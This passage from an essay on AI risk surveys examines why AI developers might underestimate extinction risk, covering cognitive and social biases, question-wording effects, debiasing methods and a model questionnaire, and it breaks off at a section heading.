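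*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group of N people, each of whom can launch a project that affects everyone. Nobody in the model is selfish or leans toward optimism. Each person estimates the project's value to the common good with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

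The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that whoever wins an item may have paid too much, since every other participant thought it was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm", but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

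Someone who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest estimating a project's value assuming that everyone else has judged it less favourably. In a version of their model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, two people should each go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's risk estimate of 3.4% is probably too low if four equally well-informed laboratories have higher estimates.

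*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent has often turned out well, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to telling people to defer to the group, but it does not affect the prediction that whoever goes ahead will tend to have a lower estimate of the risk than those who hold back.

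A better objection for AI is that the laboratories are not independent, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If half the variance in their errors were shared by all five, the lowest estimate in the example would typically be about 4.7%. If they all made the same error, there would be no such effect. But a shared error could be large, and comparing the laboratories would not reveal it.

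People can also become overoptimistic by choosing among several options. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) studies rational people who start from different beliefs and pick the action they think most likely to succeed. They are more likely to pick an action they have overrated than one they have underrated. Suppose an engineer must choose among five safety methods that each have a 60% chance of working, and independently estimates each at either 50% or 70% with equal likelihood. At least one method will get 70% in 31 cases out of 32, so the engineer's highest estimate will average about 69%.

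Van den Steen shows that people who choose the option they think best also overestimate their control over the outcome and too often expect to do better than others. Developers who rated their own company as the safest could therefore be making this error even if they felt no safer than anyone else. A company could test this by letting some engineers choose a safety method and assigning others one at random. If only the engineers who chose overrate their method, the error comes from choosing. If the assigned engineers overrate theirs just as much, the error may come from pride in their work or a sense of control.

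### Beliefs that make the work bearable

People may also believe that a danger is small because believing otherwise would be unpleasant. Economists have modelled this since Akerlof and Dickens's 1982 paper on dangerous jobs, which Molnar and Loewenstein summarise in *Thoughts and Players*. A worker who takes precautions has to keep thinking about accidents, which is frightening, so even a rational and fully informed worker may choose to believe that accidents are unlikely. The worker then feels better, but skips the precautions and is in more danger.

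Here the feeling of safety results from the low estimate, whereas in Critch's hypothesis it causes the low estimate. A survey taken at one moment would find calm people with low estimates in both cases.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) explains why a little of this optimism can benefit a person. Slightly underestimating a risk makes someone noticeably happier about the future but hardly affects the quality of their decisions. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation adds 4 units of comfort, and the harm from the resulting bad decisions is the square of the error. The net gain is then 3 units for an error of one point, 4 for two points, and 3 for three points, so it is greatest at two points. If the person suffers only a quarter of the harm, the net gain is greatest at eight points. One engineer's opinion rarely decides whether a company releases a system, so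 the engineer personally loses little by being wrong about extinction.

Studies of dangerous jobs give this theory mixed support. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* reports Viscusi's 1979 finding that workers in riskier industries thought their jobs were riskier. Workers often took jobs without fully understanding the dangers, learned from experience, and quit if the experience was bad enough relative to the wage. Econlib describes a similar result from a study of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, 24% thought their jobs were dangerous, and the share rose with the injury rate. These workers clearly didn't deny danger altogether, though they may still have underestimated it.

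Workers seem to underestimate some dangers. Seabury and colleagues cite studies by Zimolong in which construction workers underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks they rarely performed or did not fully understand. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple wagons, overestimated the risks of tasks with a dangerous reputation. In a survey of 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms, Rundmo found that people mostly associated risk with disasters and major accidents. If workers lowered their estimates to escape fear, they would have lowered them most for the frightening hazards, but these studies found the reverse. Habit is a better explanation, and it suggests that developers will underestimate the everyday failures of their systems more than a catastrophe.

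### Denial that spreads

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models how comfortable beliefs can spread through an organisation. The members work on a joint project, feel hope or dread about its outcome, and all receive the same news. When the news is bad, each member can accept it or explain it away, and those who explain it away keep working on a project they should abandon.

Suppose a safety test at an AI company gives an alarming result. If an engineer's colleagues accept the result, the company will change course, and the engineer can accept it too without much distress. If they ignore it, the company will press on, and an engineer who accepts the result has to live with expecting a disaster. This gives the engineer a much stronger reason to explain the result away too. So when other people's denial makes things worse for everyone, denial spreads, even though nobody is copying anyone else's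 reasoning.

Bénabou gives the condition under which a group can settle into either realism or denial after the same bad news:

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L).

*q* is the chance that the news is good, *H* and *L* are the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the weight of other members' choices in each person's payoff. If the project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news, and good news has an 80% chance, the left side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Both outcomes are then possible when other people's choices have a weight of more than 40%, as long as members care about their hopes neither too little nor too much.

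In Bénabou's model, denial is most likely in groups whose members share the losses and cannot easily leave. Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem of this sort, and extinction from AI would be another, since nobody could leave. People whose fate depends more on the group should be more inclined to deny bad news. This prediction conflicts with the hypothesis that feeling safe lowers risk estimates, which implies that the developers who feel most exposed should give the highest estimates.

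The model also predicts that denial spreads from leaders to their subordinates, because a leader's mistakes harm subordinates more than their mistakes harm the leader. The Challenger disaster fits this prediction poorly, because the engineers at NASA's Marshall centre did not share management's confidence.

Financial firms provide better evidence. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. People who privately expected a crash probably wouldn't have done this. But the managers may have entered the mortgage business because they already trusted house prices, which would be selection again. Foote and colleagues found that bank analysts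 understood well what falling prices would do to these securities, but thought such falls were very unlikely. An AI developer could likewise know the arguments for how AI might cause a disaster and still put the probability at 0.1%.

Experiments can rule out selection by assigning participants a stake in the outcome. In one that Bénabou cites, Mayraz made participants either buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Harris and colleagues, in which wanting an outcome did not make it seem more likely, so the effect may depend on the situation.

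The best natural test at AI companies would be a layoff or closure, because the people who lose their jobs did not choose to leave, whereas people who resign may do so because their estimates of risk have already risen. If the estimates of people who were laid off rise afterwards by more than those of colleagues who stayed, their jobs had probably been lowering their estimates. Anger at the employer could also raise estimates, so the researchers should also ask about other companies' systems.

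### What people say and what they think

Researchers may also give estimates lower than the ones they believe. Saying there is a 2% chance of extinction and that the field should take it seriously sounds careful, while saying 60% may sound unhinged. Some academics interviewed by Field and colleagues described this pressure about a related idea, that AI could improve itself. Employees have more reasons to be cautious, since an alarming figure could upset investors or colleagues, or appear in a lawsuit.

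In other settings, the pressure is to give higher estimates. A safety researcher whose friends all give 30% may be embarrassed to give 1%, and an organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe benefits if the catastrophe seems likely. Critics of the AI companies also argue that talk of danger advertises the product by making it seem very powerful. If this were the main reason for the companies' warnings, their leaders should sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon claimed that executives sound more worried in private, although that is one former employee's account.

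Researchers can test for pressure directly by telling a random half of a sample that their answers will appear under their names and the other half that their answers will be anonymous. A difference between the halves would show that people adjust what they say, and its direction would show whether the pressure to give higher or lower estimates is stronger. Feeling safe would not cause a difference, because people who feel safe believe their own low estimates.

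Some employees may not trust a promise of anonymity. The researchers could then ask each person to toss a coin privately, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they put the risk of extinction above 10%. Nobody could tell whether a particular person said "yes" because of the coin. If 65% answer "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 15 points come from the half whose coins landed tails, so about 30% of the staff put the risk above 10%. The coin makes the result less precise, so the method needs many more respondents than an ordinary question.

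One test is to look at what people do with their own money, as with the mortgage managers' houses, but this works less well for extinction. A developer who sees a 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe within 30 years should value retirement savings about 5% less, which would be too small a change to notice. A developer who sees a 50% chance might save much less, but so might someone who expects AI to make everybody rich. Holding company shares shows confidence that the company will make money, but a developer can have that confidence and still believe its products are dangerous.

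### Leaders who give high figures

Some company leaders, such as Dario Amodei, give high estimates of AI risk and continue building AI. Feeling personally safe cannot explain their high estimates, because it is supposed to lower estimates.

These leaders may think the benefits justify the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. A planner with realistic risk aversion would give up a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if that chance could not fall to zero. The result reverses only if the benefit people get from wealth can grow without limit. Few people explicitly hold that view, so the expected benefits alone probably do not explain the leaders' decisions.

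A more common justification is that someone else would build the technology anyway. Suppose a leader thinks the risk is 20% if their company stops and 18% if it continues, because they believe the company is more careful than its rivals. The leader can then give a high estimate, dread the outcome and keep building without contradicting themselves.

The two-point difference is the weak point in this argument. If the company's presence actually makes its rivals hurry, the risk might be 22% with the company and 20% without it. The leader's 18% estimate would still look sober, and a survey of only the overall risk would miss the leader's mistake about the company's effect. This mistake is quite likely, given Van den Steen's result that people tend to overrate the course they chose and their control over the outcome.

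Researchers should ask leaders for at least three estimates: the risk as things stand, the risk if their own company stopped, and the risk if every company stopped for several years. Outsiders with similar knowledge could answer the same questions about the company. If leaders and outsiders disagree mainly about how much the company reduces the risk, the leaders' bias is about their own role rather than the size of the danger.

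### Low estimates from knowledge and from ignorance

Developers may give low estimates because they know more than outsiders about how often their systems fail, what the safeguards catch and how much work it takes to make a model do anything useful for long. But they may also not have followed the debate about extinction, as Field found for many of the experts in his survey. Someone can be excellent at training models without having heard the main arguments for worrying about them.

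Gowers, a mathematician who had no part in building AI, describes a low level of concern that came from not knowing the arguments well. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) sorts the debate into layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the usual replies to them, the replies to those replies, and so on. Gowers reports having known only the first layer until recently, and having relied mainly, in a long recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025, on the point that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone.

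Gowers had also avoided learning more, because believing in a 30% chance of extinction within five years would have brought unwelcome moral duties. Gowers compares this with never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of having to become a vegetarian. So a survey that found low estimates among people who did not know the arguments would not prove that ignorance was the original cause, since they might have stayed ignorant because it was comfortable.

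Offering people the arguments about AI risk can separate those who have not come across them from those who are protecting a comfortable belief. Bénabou cites experiments in which a significant share of participants paid to avoid learning exactly how they ranked on intelligence or attractiveness. Researchers could offer developers a paid hour with the best arguments on both sides. Those who had not come across the arguments should mostly accept, while those protecting a belief should decline more often, especially if they had a lot to lose. Busy people will decline too, so a comparison group should get the same offer on a subject unrelated to AI.

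If developers give low estimates because they know more, they should also make better forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a particular safeguard will fail within a year. If they forecast such events badly, their low estimates would deserve less trust, whatever caused the estimates.

Several causes can act on the same person, and a single survey cannot separate them all. The table lists the observation that would best identify each one.

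| Cause of low estimates | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived invulnerability | People who think they would escape other harms also give lower estimates of extinction | Ask a random half about their own prospects first and see whether their estimates are lower |
| Selection into the job | Estimates are low before people join and do not fall afterwards | Question applicants, including those who decline offers, and question them again two years later |
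| Choosing among options | People overrate the method or company they chose | Compare engineers who choose a safety method with engineers who get one at random |
| Convenient belief | Estimates fall once people have a stake, especially if they cannot easily leave | Question staff before and after a layoff that they did not choose |
| Pressure on what people say | Named answers differ from anonymous ones | Randomly assign people to answer under their names or anonymously |
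| Better knowledge | People with low estimates also forecast nearer events well | Score the same people on questions with answers within a year or two |
| Not knowing the arguments | Estimates change once people have heard the arguments | Give a random half an hour with the best arguments on both sides |

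## Wording the questions

A small change to a question can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Feeling safe could easily have a smaller effect, so nobody could detect it by asking developers one question and the public a slightly different one. Researchers need to ask every group the same question in the same words.

### Define the event, the period and the people harmed

The first step is to choose an event that people who disagree about AI could later agree had or had not happened. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert answered 50%. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute could say at once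 that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

Questions about the worst outcomes are often less precise. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Katja Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% median refers to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. The two outcomes need separate questions because a developer might expect to be fine if humanity is disempowered but not if it goes extinct.

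The period each question covers needs an end date. Without one, a person who expects extinction in five years and a person who expects it in three centuries can give the same answer. A date within about ten years also makes it likely that respondents would be alive to be harmed. But a short period produces very small probabilities, which people find hard to express.

### Choose how people give the number

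In the 2023 survey, half the respondents saw a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each. The other half saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. One milestone was high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, people who saw fixed years gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while people who saw fixed probabilities gave it the same chance within 17 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction.

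One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% requires people to accept that it will. Many people think extinction will never happen, so it is better to ask them for the chance of it by fixed years. Even an imperfect format can track changes in opinion if it stays the same. The longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was still shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave for both formats combined.

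The description of the milestone mattered more than the format. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, about 70 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the researchers do not know why they aren't. Only the question about tasks also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one of these things at a time. Grace and colleagues had test respondents think aloud while answering, which is an easy way to find out whether people understand a question as its author intended.

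A much larger effect appeared among non-experts. Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. With eight billion people alive, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270.

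Psychologists call the influence of a recently seen number on people's answers anchoring. But the follow-up changed both the examples and the format, and readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which had mattered. One thought the format had, because people mostly see odds used for unlikely things such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things such as elections. Another thought the examples had, and proposed giving some people the rare events as percentages and others common events as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

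Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers. Grace doubts that it undermines their 5% median, because someone whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably come across other tiny probabilities along the way, also give slightly higher estimates. But the argument about whole numbers works only for people who already had a number in mind. Someone who just feels that extinction is "unlikely" has to turn that feeling into a figure, and 5 looks small on a scale from 0 to 100.

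*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained what 0%, 50% and 100% mean. That prevents some misunderstandings but doesn't help respondents tell 1% from 0.001%. A better aid would be a list of evenly spaced examples, from a coin toss to a lightning strike, with each chance written both as a percentage and as odds. A random half of the developers and a random half of the public should not see the list. If the list lowers the public's answers far more than the developers', part of any gap between the groups comes from different amounts of practice with small numbers rather than from how safe people feel.

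### Break the event into routes, and the alternative too

People judge the probability of a description, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory on this finding in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, a person weighs the evidence for a hypothesis A against the evidence for its alternative B, and the judged probability of A is

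P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence the person has for each. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but the longer description generally gets at least as much support. Splitting a description into its parts like this is called unpacking. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, suggest that it works by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked and by making the listed ones more prominent.

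Suppose an engineer's support for "AI causes human extinction" is 1 and their support for "it does not" is 19, so their estimate is 1/20, or 5%. Rewording the question could change that estimate without adding any evidence about AI. If the survey names three routes to extinction (loss of control, deliberate misuse, and a war fought with AI weapons), and the engineer's support for the three together is 2, the estimate becomes 2/21, or 9.5%. If the survey instead names ways of avoiding extinction, such as safety methods that work or governments that stop dangerous projects, and this doubles the support on that side to 38, the estimate becomes 1/39, or 2.6%. Naming both sets gives 2/40, which is 5% again.

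Expertise does not prevent the effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and "none of the above" got 50% on average. The other half also saw appendicitis and two more illnesses listed by name. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69%, and gastroenteritis got 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. The doctors knew their answers had to add up to 100%, so imposing that rule on a survey of AI risk would not remove the problem.

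In another of their experiments, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart-attack patient, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and another group put the chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%.

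Adding up estimates for many routes to an AI catastrophe will therefore tend to overstate the total. Unpacking a risk into specific causes may also explain why researchers gave a higher median for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general. But unpacking does not always raise estimates. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples had no effect and listing unusual ones lowered estimates. If a survey asked about extinction through two far-fetched routes "or any other", people might think mainly about the far-fetched ones and give a lower estimate.

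Routes are still worth asking about, because two groups may disagree about only one of them. To avoid inflating the estimate:

1. Ask for the total first, as a question with two sides: the chance that the event happens and the chance that it does not.
2. Show a list of routes to the event and an equally detailed list of ways in which it might fail to happen, and ask for the total again.
3. Ask how the second total divides among the routes, by main cause, so that overlapping routes don't count twice and the parts cannot exceed the whole.
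4. Publish both totals. If they differ, the survey can't show which is more accurate.

The second list follows Redelmeier and colleagues, who recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. To reduce overconfidence in a favoured diagnosis, they suggest listing the separate possibilities within its alternative. The list matters most for people with strong opinions, because Koehler and colleagues found that the more evidence people had for one possibility, the less weight they gave to the separate possibilities within its alternative.

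The two lists also help test whether feeling safe lowers developers' estimates. An engineer who works on safeguards can picture in detail how people would avert a disaster, while a safety researcher can picture in detail how one would start. That difference alone could lead them to give very different estimates. If the gap narrows once both have read the same lists, it came partly from what each had in mind.

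### Ask what would happen under different conditions

An estimate of AI risk combines a belief about how fast AI will improve with a belief about how well people will control it. Conditional questions, in which respondents first assume that something is true, can separate the two beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such questions about its scenarios of slow and rapid progress by 2030. The table shows its experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and adds two earlier dates.

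| By the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two scenarios, people who accepted every figure in the table would still give different totals for 2100 if they expected different speeds of progress. Someone who gave rapid progress a 50% chance would arrive at 6%, and someone who gave it a 90% chance would arrive at 9.2%.

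People can also give the same total for different reasons. For example, a developer might be 90% sure of rapid progress and put the risk at 2% if it comes and 1% if it doesn't, for a total of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 1% = 1.9%. An academic might give rapid progress only a 10% chance but put the risk at 10% if it comes and 1% if it doesn't, which also totals 1.9%. The developer thinks people can manage rapid progress, while the academic doubts that it will happen, so only the developer's estimate could be low because of a sense of control.

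The risk under rapid progress still depends on more than control. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protections before the death toll reached 10%. Respondents may also assume that rapid progress comes with weak regulation. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would have to specify that nobody can halt a system after its release.

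The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. It divided each respondent's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. This comparison is useful because some people give high estimates for every danger. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. A developer with low estimates for all three probably doubts disasters in general, while one whose estimate is low only for AI may know more about it or may trust the field too much.

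### Ask about the event before the person

Respondents should estimate how likely an event is before they answer questions about their own lives, so that thoughts of a secure job don't influence the estimate. Only the randomly chosen half in the order test should answer the personal questions first.

For the personal questions, respondents should assume that the event has happened and judge separately the likelihood of harm to themselves, to a typical colleague and to a typical adult in their country.

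Questions about different companies should also use identical wording. A survey should ask how likely a system built by a named company is to cause a particular harm, and repeat the question for several companies in random order, including the respondent's employer. Engineers will recognise their employer's name, but the wording gives them no extra reason to favour it. "How likely are your safeguards to fail?" and "How likely is a rival to release a dangerous system?" are poor questions to compare because they concern different events, and the first reminds people of the safeguards.

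### Do such surveys put extinction into people's heads?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism that would cause it. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the format does not allow other ways of framing risk or concern.

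Grace's replies deal mostly with who answered. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Even if the 5% who quit had been the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the second question about extinction, the median would still be 5%. Half the respondents had considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Grace adds that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

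These replies don't settle whether the questions are leading. The assumption about high-level machine intelligence probably made little difference, since the direct questions about extinction did not include it and the medians were similar. Naming a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, might well have raised the estimates, if support theory is right. The effect of merely mentioning extinction is harder to judge, but researchers could adapt the experiment with the medical students to test it, asking half of a sample how likely AI is to cause extinction by 2100 and the other half how likely it is not to. If people lean toward whatever outcome a question mentions, the two averages will add up to more than 100%.

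Researchers can address much of the criticism while still asking for numbers. They can start with O'Donovan and colleagues' open question about what worries people most, so that nothing else in the survey suggests an answer first. They can let respondents answer that an event is impossible. Dietterich also complained that nobody had to justify their predictions. Respondents could do so in a few sentences, as the forecasting panel's members do.

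### A model set of questions

The questions below are for AI developers. Researchers could also ask academics and the public the same questions if they left the employer's name out of question 8.

1. What one thing most worries you about AI?
2. How likely is it that by the end of 2030 AI will match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks?
3. How likely is each of these before the end of 2036?
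   - (a) AI puts at least a fifth of the workers in your country out of work.
   - (b) AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.
   - (c) AI causes the death of every human being.
   - (d) A nuclear war kills more than 10% of the world's population.
4. Here are some ways in which (c) could happen, and some ways in which it could fail to happen. How likely do you now think (c) is?
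5. Assume that AI does reach the level in question 2. How likely are (b) and (c)? Now assume that it does not. How likely are they?
6. Assume that AI reaches that level and that nobody can halt or change a system after its release. How likely are (b) and (c)?
7. Suppose that (a) has happened. How likely is it that you have lost your job? A typical colleague? A typical worker in your country? Now suppose that (b) has happened. How likely is it to have killed you? A typical colleague? A typical adult in your country?
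8. How likely is it that a system built by [company] will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2036? (Repeat for five companies.)
9. How likely is it that AI will cause your own death before the end of 2036?
10. What are your main reasons for your answers to question 3?

AI either reaches the level in question 2 or does not, and question 5 covers both cases. A respondent's answers to questions 2 and 5 should therefore combine to give their answer to question 3. If they don't, the respondent has probably not thought the matter through.

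Questions 3, 7 and 9 can reveal perceived invulnerability even in one person's answers. Someone who puts (c) at 2% but their own chance of being killed by AI at 0.5% is treating themselves as an exception, since few people would die of something else first within ten years. Question 7 can catch a subtler version of the same mistake. A developer who puts (b) at 4% and (c) at 1% believes that a quarter of such catastrophes would kill everyone, so their own chance of dying in one must be at least 25%. If they answer 5%, they are assuming they would survive most of the catastrophes that they believe would kill everyone.

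These contradictions show that a person feels unduly safe, but not that the feeling lowered their estimate of (c). To test that, researchers need the order test, in which a random half of respondents answer questions 7 and 9 right after question 1. If feeling safe is the cause, any drop in that half's answers to 3(c) should be largest among people who think they are much safer than their colleagues.

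## Running an elicitation and combining the answers

An organiser who suspects that developers feel too safe could try to correct that feeling before asking for probabilities. Psychologists have tried this with health risks, mostly without success. It is easier to change the elicitation, the planned procedure for obtaining them from people.

### Trying to change the person

Weinstein and Klein (2002, first published in 1995) noted in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* that some earlier attempts to inform people about their own risks had not changed their beliefs, and that others had changed them too little to affect what people did. In four studies, they varied how people learned or thought about risk factors. None of the methods meant to reduce optimism did so reliably, and some exercises meant to increase it did.

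Weinstein (1983) describes an experiment with 88 psychology students that suggests why such exercises can backfire. Students became more optimistic after rating themselves on a list of risk factors, but less optimistic when given information about their peers' ratings. This fits Weinstein's 1980 finding that people overlook the points in other people's favour. A developer who lists their company's safeguards just before estimating a risk could become more confident in the same way.

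Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, but their results for articles and videos conflicted. They asked 350 Polish adults to rate the chance of catching COVID-19, on a scale from 1 to 11, for themselves and for a friend of the same age and gender. People who had read nothing beforehand gave themselves 5.65 and the friend 6.22. People who had read an article about others carefully following the health rules gave 5.99 and 6.08, so the gap almost disappeared. An article about people ignoring the rules left the gap in place. In a second experiment, which used videos, footage of people ignoring the rules removed the gap instead. A third experiment, which used both articles and videos, reproduced this contradiction.

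The experiments also did not show that anyone's estimate became more accurate, since the researchers only compared people's answers with one another. And because extinction would kill everyone, there is no gap to remove between a person's own risk and a friend's.

Telling people their actual risk may work better. Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination*, told people how protected they were against disease. But this method requires the risk to be reasonably well known, and nobody can tell a developer the actual risk of an AI catastrophe.

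*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 71 analysts who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment and 118 master's students. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The training took about 40 minutes and included a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation bias on a test afterwards, but the study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Reducing confirmation bias would not necessarily raise low risk estimates, because the bias also leads people to hold on to high ones.

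An advantage of changing the procedure is that nobody has to admit to feeling too safe. The table lists what researchers have tested each method on. They haven't tested any of the methods on perceived invulnerability among people who build AI.

| Method | Tested on feeling safer than others? | Tested on accuracy of forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about how other people behave | Yes, with conflicting results | No |
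| Short training about confirmation bias | No | No, only on test questions about reasoning |
| Starting from similar past cases | No | Yes, as part of probability training |
| Imagining that the failure has happened | No | No, only on the reasons people give |
| Probability training and teamwork | No | Yes, on world events |
| Predicting another group's forecast | No | Yes, on outcomes within a month |
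| The IDEA protocol | No | Yes, on world events |
| The Delphi study of AI experts | No | No |
| Debate between AI-risk sceptics and worried experts | No | Not yet, though most of its short-term questions have answers by 2030 |

### Similar cases and imagined failures

In 1993, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways of forecasting a project. Someone who takes the "inside view" thinks about the plan and its likely obstacles. Someone who takes the "outside view" looks at how similar projects turned out. Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months but took eight years. After making the same optimistic forecast as everyone else, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

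An AI company can take the outside view of a delayed release or a security breach, estimating its probability from how often such things have happened. For a catastrophe, people disagree about which past cases are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exchange between sceptics about AI risk and worried experts. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both sides took an outside view but reached very different answers. An organiser should therefore ask panellists to name several sets of past cases, and the rate each one implies, before they settle on a probability. A panellist who thinks only of technologies that turned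 out safe will then have to defend that choice.

Panellists can also imagine that the failure has already happened and explain why. Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested a version of this in 1989. People who treated an event as certain gave more reasons for it, and more specific ones, than people who treated it as merely possible. It made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. The experiments did not measure how well people forecast events.

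The exercise could help an engineer who has never pictured their own safeguards failing. It could also make failure seem more likely than it is, so panellists should spend equal time on both outcomes. They might write for ten minutes on why, by January 2037, an AI system has killed a tenth of humanity, then for another ten on why nothing of the kind has happened.

### Training and teams

The strongest evidence that a procedure can improve forecasts comes from a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported the first two years' results in 2014. They randomly assigned some volunteers to short training in probability, which taught them to start from similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for common biases. They also assigned some to work in teams and others to work alone.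 Training and teamwork each improved accuracy, as did putting the best forecasters from the first year together in elite teams.

Most of the tournament's questions were resolved within months, so forecasters could see their mistakes and correct them, which nobody can do with forecasts of extinction. Training may still help a panel, for example by teaching people to tell 1% from 0.1%. Using teams is riskier in a company, where colleagues may already share a belief that their safeguards work.

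### Rewarding people for predicting another group

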